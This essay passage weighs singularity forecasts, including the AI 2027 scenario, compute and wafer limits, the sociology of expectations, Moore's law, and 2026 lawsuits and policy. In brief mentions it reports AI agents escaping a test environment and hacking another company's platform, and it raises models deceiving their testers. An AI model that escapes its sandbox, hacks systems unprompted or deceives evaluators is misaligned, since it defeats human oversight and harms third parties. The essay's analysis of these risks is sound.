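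Altman is more explicit about ownership than one might expect from the head of an AI company. He writes that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". But he puts this second, after making AI safe, and does not explain why the few companies that own or rent the computers would share them. Kurzweil's reply to critics who feared a divide between rich and poor takes up about one page of a 672-page book. *AI 2027* handles the subject best. In one of its endings, the US president uses emergency powers to shut down the five leading rivals' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

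The same scenario includes a lot of opposition. OpenBrain's approval rating falls to minus 35 per cent, and 20 per cent of Americans come to regard AI as the country's most important problem. This has little effect for most of the story because, according to a note, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to stop the company. No local objection delays a data centre before the committee votes.

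That looks like a mistake, because much of the actual opposition in 2026 was local, including the midterm election measures against data centres. A county can refuse planning permission without understanding superintelligence or waiting for Congress.

But the outcome in *AI 2027* depends partly on a committee's decision, not only on technology. In one ending, the ten-member committee votes 6–4 to continue and nearly everyone dies. In the other, two more members favour slowing down, partly because of public pressure, so the vote is 6–4 the other way and people survive. The critics could still object that nobody outside the committee gets a vote, and that readers may come to see this as normal.

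### When an omission changes the date

The critics' third premise, that omissions make choices look inevitable, combines a complaint about politics with one about accuracy. A forecast that leaves something out can still be accurate. Past chip prices already reflect engineers' wages, mining and tax breaks, so a forecaster can extend the falling trend without listing them, as long as these stay roughly as they were.

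The effect of a changed condition depends on whether it lowers the level of a growing quantity or slows its growth. In Kurzweil's calculation, computations per dollar rise a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, or about tenfold every year and a half. If the world spent only $100 billion a year on computation instead of $1 trillion, his hardware target would slip by a year and a half. But if lower spending also doubled the time each tenfold improvement takes, he would need ten improvements over 30 years, and the date would move to the early 2060s.

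Dean's supplement forecasts a limit of the more serious kind, a shortage of wafers after 2027. He expected it to cut growth in the number of chips from about 1.65-fold a year to 1.25-fold. With chips getting 1.35 times as efficient each year, computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. If a milestone needed a hundred times as much computing power as the world has at the end of 2027, the slowdown would delay it from 2033 to 2036.

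In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives just before this limit would begin to matter. A forecaster who moved the scenario two or three years later would have to change more than the dates, because progress would by then depend on how fast TSMC can build factories.

The pay of data workers, by contrast, would hardly affect the date. Dean projected that the leading company would spend about $120 billion on computing in 2027. If OpenBrain doubled the pay of its 20,000 data workers to $200 an hour, it would need another $4 billion, about 3 per cent of that. Even if all of this came out of the computing budget, the delay would be about ten days, because the company's computing power more than triples each year. Omitting these workers would not make the forecast wrong, but readers would not learn that AI companies depend on them and could easily afford to pay them much better.

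Forecasts based on careful counts of chips and dollars can also be wrong. Dean projected that the leading company's model of early 2026 would take 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, some of which were among the best in the world. That is less than a fortieth of Dean's figure. A shortage of chips for very large training runs would therefore have delayed these models less than Dean's supplement suggests. Kaplan still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments.

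Local opposition could affect either the level or the growth rate. If one county rejects a data centre and the company builds it in the next state a few months later, the date barely moves. If many counties reject them every year and companies can't find enough sites with power, growth slows. Goldman Sachs' forecast of late openings is consistent with both possibilities, because it combines cancelled data centres with delayed ones, which still add to the total when they open.

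## Evidence from sociology: how expectations shape what gets built

Companies order chips and sign electricity contracts years before they can know what AI will do or what customers will pay for it. They have to act on expectations, as do their investors and the residents who oppose their data centres. Sociologists who study such expectations mostly ask what they lead people to do, whether or not they are accurate. A singularity forecast that attracts enough money or opposition can change the outcome it describes.

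### How a shared story coordinates people

Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but investors have to keep paying. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, add that expectations guide research and give people an idea of their role in it. Many of these expectations are informal. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* contrasts them with foresight studies, in which experts deliberately set out possible futures.

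The idea of the singularity has brought investors and companies together. In 2010, the founders of the AI company DeepMind met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference on the subject, and he became one of their first investors. They had no product to sell, but they and Thiel already took the possibility of a singularity seriously.

In *Imagined futures*, the German sociologist Jens Beckert (2013) calls such beliefs "fictional expectations". People who face deep uncertainty can't calculate the best choice, he explains, so they picture a future, tell a story about how the present leads to it, and act as if the story were true. He borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that novelists only pretend to make assertions. But readers accept a novel by convention, whereas investors want to know whether a plan could work and may drop it if new facts suggest it won't.

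In this sense a business plan, an inflation forecast and Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 are all fictional, because each describes something that nobody can observe yet. Calling a forecast fictional is therefore not a criticism, and it doesn't distinguish the singularity from more respectable forecasts. Beckert also thinks it is a mistake to mock economic forecasts for being wrong, since nobody can foresee the future, and he prefers to study their effects. But accuracy is still worth judging, because some forecasters are more accurate than others and investors have good reason to care which.

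Some forecasts do more than others to bring about what they predict. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Greek and Portuguese borrowing costs fell immediately, although neither country's economy had changed, as Beckert (2016) recounts in *Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism*. In 1999 James Glassman and Kevin Hassett predicted in their book *Dow 36,000* that the main US share index would more than triple within about six years, but in 2005 it was still close to its 1999 level. Draghi's bank could create euros and buy bonds with them, so investors had grounds to believe him and to expect others to do so, whereas Glassman and Hassett had no such means of raising share prices. The heads of AI companies are somewhere in between, since they can spend billions on trying to make a prediction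 come true but can't guarantee that the research will work.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and politics, use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for a society's shared visions of a desirable future, which its institutions support and which people expect science and technology to deliver. Their 2009 paper compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as a responsible regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. The two countries' policies and protests differed even though the physics was the same. An imaginary can therefore influence how a country uses a technology, but the comparison doesn't show that it can make a technology work.

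### Moore's law as a planning target

The chip industry is the best-documented case of people turning a forecast into a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, had a few data points that showed the number of components on a chip doubling every year. He extended the trend for ten years, from about 60 components to about 60,000. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that his main aim was to tell people that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. The ten-year projection proved accurate, and in 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years.

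Self-fulfilment can't explain much of the early success of Moore's forecasts. Moore later said he didn't think anybody was planning their business around the 1975 forecast, according to Mollick (2006). He also had inside knowledge, since the last point on his 1965 graph represented a device Fairchild had not yet released.

Moore's forecast later became a target. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that chipmakers came to leave much of their long-range research to equipment suppliers, universities and consortia. These organisations depend on one another's work but can't see all of it. For example, a firm that develops a machine for printing finer circuits will lose money if the matching chemicals arrive three years late. If everyone works towards the same published date, each can invest without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

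Moore and his closest associates promoted the law and set up national and then international roadmaps for the industry, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020). They had a commercial motive. Intel, which Moore had co-founded, needed other companies to develop materials and equipment on time, and the roadmaps helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

The target also seems to have made progress faster. The international roadmap scheduled a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, each doubling the number of components in a given area. Moore writes that once companies recognised this pace, they moved to a new generation every two years to get ahead of their competitors. Over twelve years, a two-year cycle produces a 64-fold increase in components, compared with 16-fold for a three-year cycle.

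But publishing a curve does not ensure that an industry will follow it. In 1975 Moore also extrapolated the size of silicon wafers, partly to show how ridiculous such exercises can be, and got a 57-inch wafer for 2000, which nobody built. The target for components per chip held because each step was physically possible and profitable, and because companies kept increasing their research. Bloom found an eighteenfold rise in research effort, which suggests that the shared target brought in people and money but did not make the problems easier.

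Some of the law's reputation also comes from changes to its wording. Mollick describes several laws, with doubling times of one year, two years or 18 months, that people later remembered as one. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, reprinted Moore's graph in two popular articles without explaining that it left out the chips of 1965 to 1968, which would have fallen below the line. The meaning of "singularity" has changed in a similar way from Ulam's memoir to Altman's podcasts.

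Engineers and managers nevertheless came to see Moore's law as outside their control. Mody writes that even chief executives felt locked in because they believed their competitors were. A human agreement can thus look like technological determinism to the people who keep it going. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* likewise argues that nothing about the law was inevitable, and credits it to engineers and market incentives.

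Moore's law gave suppliers a specific target and a date for reaching it. The singularity can't serve as a target in the same way, because "human life changes irreversibly around 2045" doesn't describe anything an engineer could work on. Narrower goals, such as a test score or an AI system that can do a researcher's job, are closer to Moore's law. Expectations can also enter a company's rules directly. Anthropic, for example, declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met, partly because of progress it expected.

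### Jedlička's social singularity

Moore's law attracted cooperation, but expectations can also attract opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for an extreme case, a break in how society behaves caused by people expecting the technological singularity. It happens when their reactions become strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI. The technological singularity might follow later, or the reaction might prevent it.

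Jedlička starts from two 2025 scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the other by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In both, people slowly lose influence as AI takes over economic, cultural and political decisions. Jedlička objects that every feedback loop in these scenarios makes matters worse. In them, unemployment leads to dependence and dependence to weaker institutions, while hardly anyone organises to stop the process.

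Jedlička thinks history makes it unlikely that people will stay passive about AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won rules on its use. People act on what they believe about a technology, so whether the public blames AI for a layoff may matter more than whether AI caused it. Jedlička imagines two political blocs, one of people whose jobs depend on AI companies and one of people who have lost work or independence to AI.

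The examples support his claim that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance changes the outcome. He admits the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and mechanised weaving and threshing both spread. The machine-breakers were also reacting to machines that already existed, whereas a social singularity requires people to react to one that doesn't exist. Opposition to nuclear power after a few accidents may be a closer parallel.

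Jedlička's concept also shares some of the original's faults. He gives no date, probability or measure of how large a reaction has to be. The European Union's AI Act may already have been a social singularity if any change in AI governance counts, but then the word is far too dramatic. If only a halt or a revolution counts, there hasn't been one. He says his framework is not a predictive model, so it works better as a list of things that scenario writers forget than as a forecast.

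### The lawsuit and the renaming of AI

Two events in the autumn of 2026 provide a partial test. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs draw much of their case from the companies' own leaders. They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly". They then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Amodei's phrase covers many outcomes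 short of extinction, so it is weaker support for their most frightening claim than it first appears.

The plaintiffs are trying to stop a technology because of what its makers expect it to become, which is close to what Jedlička describes. They also object to the language of inevitability, and Swenson quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. But expectation is only part of their case, which begins with an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. The lawsuit will redirect the technology only if a judge grants what the plaintiffs ask for.

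The other event was an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". President Trump signed it after a summit with technology executives, and it requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

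The wording of Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" fits Jedlička's description of a society that acts as if the technological threshold were already under way. The order does little in substance, because a new name doesn't change what anyone may build. The motive may also have been more ordinary. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's view that the order was an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

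The new name does make some forecasts harder to judge. Suppose someone predicted in 2025 that the US government would officially recognise superintelligence by 2030. The order arguably makes that prediction correct, even though an agency could now apply the term to a program that sorts letters.

A voluntary accord that technology companies signed on the same day may have more effect. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If they do, fear of future AI will have changed how companies work, though the summer's hacking incidents probably contributed too. Together, these events are good evidence that expectations affect AI governance, but they are not yet evidence of a break.

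### Comparisons with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In a 2008 article and the book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he found that both groups of writers feel out of place in a flawed world, expect a new one soon, and believe that people will enter it in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, this means minds that run on machines. Geraci also argued that such promises help researchers win prestige and funding, which fits the sociology of expectations.

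In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the hope of living on as software with religious belief in life after death, and questioned whether the software version is more scientific. One well-known difficulty is that a computer could run two copies of the same mind. They can't both be the original person, since they would live separate lives, and neither is the better candidate. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's merger, but Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require anyone to survive as software.

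In a 2020 article, the anthropologist Beth Singler examined tweets by people who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", for instance when a website showed their work to a large audience. Many were probably joking, but they still spoke of a recommendation program as something that hands out favours for reasons nobody can know. Her work suggests that religious language about AI extends beyond a few believers in Silicon Valley.

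These studies can help explain why the singularity appeals to people and why the accounts so often end in paradise or destruction, but they can't show whether AI will improve itself. Climate scientists also warn of a coming disaster, call for people to change their behaviour and describe a better world that could follow, but their forecasts are based on physics. People also eradicated smallpox, an ancient disease whose end a prophet might have promised.

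The comparison has some use as a warning. Someone who wants to escape death has a motive, unrelated to computers, to believe the singularity will arrive in 2045, and should therefore check the evidence more carefully. Believers can also protect a prophecy by reinterpreting it after it fails. Kurzweil's category of "essentially correct" predictions comes close to this, but the AI Futures Project has been more open about its misses.

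### Ideology and the charge of hype

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, offer a more political account in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements with roughly these aims: transhumanism (to enhance people), extropianism (to extend life and intelligence without limit), singularitarianism (to bring about a good singularity), cosmism (to spread through space), rationalism (to reason better), effective altruism (to do the most good with a given amount of money) and longtermism (to put the far future first). Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share people and funding, inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and lead companies to pursue AGI.

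Parts of this history are well supported. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist, and Good saw human breeding as a fallback. People in these circles also helped pay for the research; Thiel, for example, invested in DeepMind.

The word "bundle" hides important disagreements, though. Some of the people it covers want to build AGI as soon as possible and others campaign to stop it, so a theory that explains both positions by the same ideology can't predict which one a person will take. The link with eugenics has the same limits as the link with science fiction. It is a good reason to look for contempt towards disabled or poor people in plans for the future, but it isn't evidence about whether software can improve software.

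Gebru and Torres make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for, but nobody can specify every use of a system meant for any task. They recommend building systems with a limited purpose. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could agree, and might consider the recommendation more urgent.

In September 2026, Gebru and Emily Bender, the linguist who called *AI 2027* fan fiction, argued that AI companies had exaggerated a series of achievements and incidents that summer, and that journalists had repeated the companies' language. In *「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), the Japanese edition of their essay for MIT Technology Review, they write that the hacking incidents were security failures, that the mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts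 blame from a company to its product.

Their charge about mathematics looks weak now, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within about ten weeks, and marketing cannot produce a valid proof. Their point about hacking is partly right, but it is compatible with the companies' account. A system that gets in through weak security has still broken in, and one that looks for such weaknesses without being told to is worrying.

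The argument about blame is the strongest of the three, because people decide to build, connect and release these systems, no matter how capable the systems are. But talk of lost control hasn't protected the companies from legal risk. The November plaintiffs used it against them, arguing that a company that admits it can't control a product should not sell it.

### What motives can show

Some critics think that even warnings about AI are a sales technique. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) says in *Things I Read About AI in 2026* that companies raised their valuations before selling shares by telling stories of a product powerful enough to end life on Earth. He quotes the novelist Arundhati Roy, who argues that predictions of extinction add to the companies' mystique, while specific complaints about harm threaten the companies.

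Salvaggio also criticises Jacob Coxon, an engineer whose departure from Anthropic attracted wide attention in 2026. Coxon had said it was "kind of important" that everyone who writes science fiction about AI concludes that a much smarter machine could take over. Salvaggio is right that this is poor evidence, since novelists need a conflict and a harmless machine doesn't provide one, but Coxon may have had better reasons.

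The sales theory fits some of the facts. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest such offering on record, after months of warnings from its chief executive. But investors could have bought the shares because of the company's revenue, and one successful sale can't show whether the warnings helped. The theory explains earlier warnings less well. Musk made his remark about the demon in 2014 and Altman wrote about the threat to humanity early in 2015, before they and others founded OpenAI, so neither had an AI model to sell. Legal duty could also explain why Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, since the law requires companies to disclose serious risks in that kind of filing.

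Warning about AI can also carry financial and legal risks. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down. Three of the companies' leaders had helped to attract that lawsuit by wanting to go slower, and within two months they had also helped to attract another over their failure to stop.

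A speaker's motives affect how strong a statement is as evidence. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a chief executive privately expects AGI soon. If she would announce this 90 per cent of the time when she believes it and 80 per cent of the time when she doesn't, her announcement raises the chance that she believes it only to 53 per cent. Suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that an employee believes a warning he would have to give up a fortune to issue. If he would issue it 20 per cent of the time when he believes it and 1 per cent of the time when he doesn't, issuing it raises the chance that he believes it to 95 per cent. His sacrifice shows that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong, as sincere people often are.

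The same discount applies to critics. Bender co-wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against AI hype, and advocacy groups raise money by opposing technology companies. A critic who has called AI a fraud for years may find a new proof as hard to accept as a founder finds a slowdown. The critics may still be right about wages or liability, and readers can check those claims without trusting anyone's motives.

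### Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome

Expectations also make forecasts harder to score. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example of what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Customers believe a rumour that a sound bank will fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A self-defeating prophecy leads people to prevent what it predicts, as most people who warn about AI hope their warnings will.

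A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the risk of disaster both without precautions and after a warning. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent without precautions, and a warning has a 60 per cent chance of producing precautions that would cut it to 5 per cent. The overall risk after a warning is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5, or 15 per cent. The forecaster can honestly publish both figures if the condition for each is stated. If no disaster happens, critics will probably quote only the 30 per cent figure.

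Sometimes a forecaster can publish a figure that remains correct after everyone has read it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani worked out conditions for this in 1954. In the example below, the risk is 40 per cent if nobody warns of it. In the middle column, people take precautions in proportion to the published risk, and every 10 percentage points of published risk lower the actual risk by 5 points. In the last column, nobody does anything until the published risk reaches 30 per cent, when the government imposes a ban.

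| Published risk | Actual risk with gradual precautions | Actual risk with a sudden ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 27% | 27% | 40% |
| 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% |

If people respond to a forecast with gradual precautions, a forecast of about 27 per cent is correct. If they respond with a sudden ban, no published forecast can be correct, because a forecast below 30 per cent leaves the risk at 40 per cent, and a forecast of 30 per cent or more reduces it to 10. The kind of break that Jedlička describes would put forecasters in the second position. The more abruptly society reacts to predictions of a singularity, the less anyone can learn from them about what will happen.

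AI forecasts are even harder to assess because they may both speed up and slow down the development they predict. A prediction of superintelligence in 2028 can persuade an investor to fund a data centre and a county to refuse permission for one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Some warnings fail for reasons other than people acting on them. Von Foerster's population doomsday never arrived, but that doesn't prove his warning prevented it, since families had many reasons to have fewer children. People also disagree about how much the warnings about the millennium bug prevented. Companies spent heavily to stop computers from failing on 1 January 2000, and few did. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although these countries may have benefited from repairs that software suppliers made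 elsewhere.

Scientists had better evidence for their warning about the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases from refrigerators and spray cans would destroy ozone. Governments agreed to limit these gases in 1987, so the worst outcome never happened, but researchers could still test the mechanism by measuring the chemistry in the atmosphere and watching ozone respond as emissions fell.

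Testing a warning about AI requires similar intermediate measurements. If AI development were deliberately slowed, nobody could score the AI Futures Project's dates directly. But its forecasters could also predict how much a given cut in computing power would delay an automated researcher, or how often models will deceive their testers if training methods stay the same. If some companies slowed down and others did not, comparing them would provide at least a rough check on such predictions.
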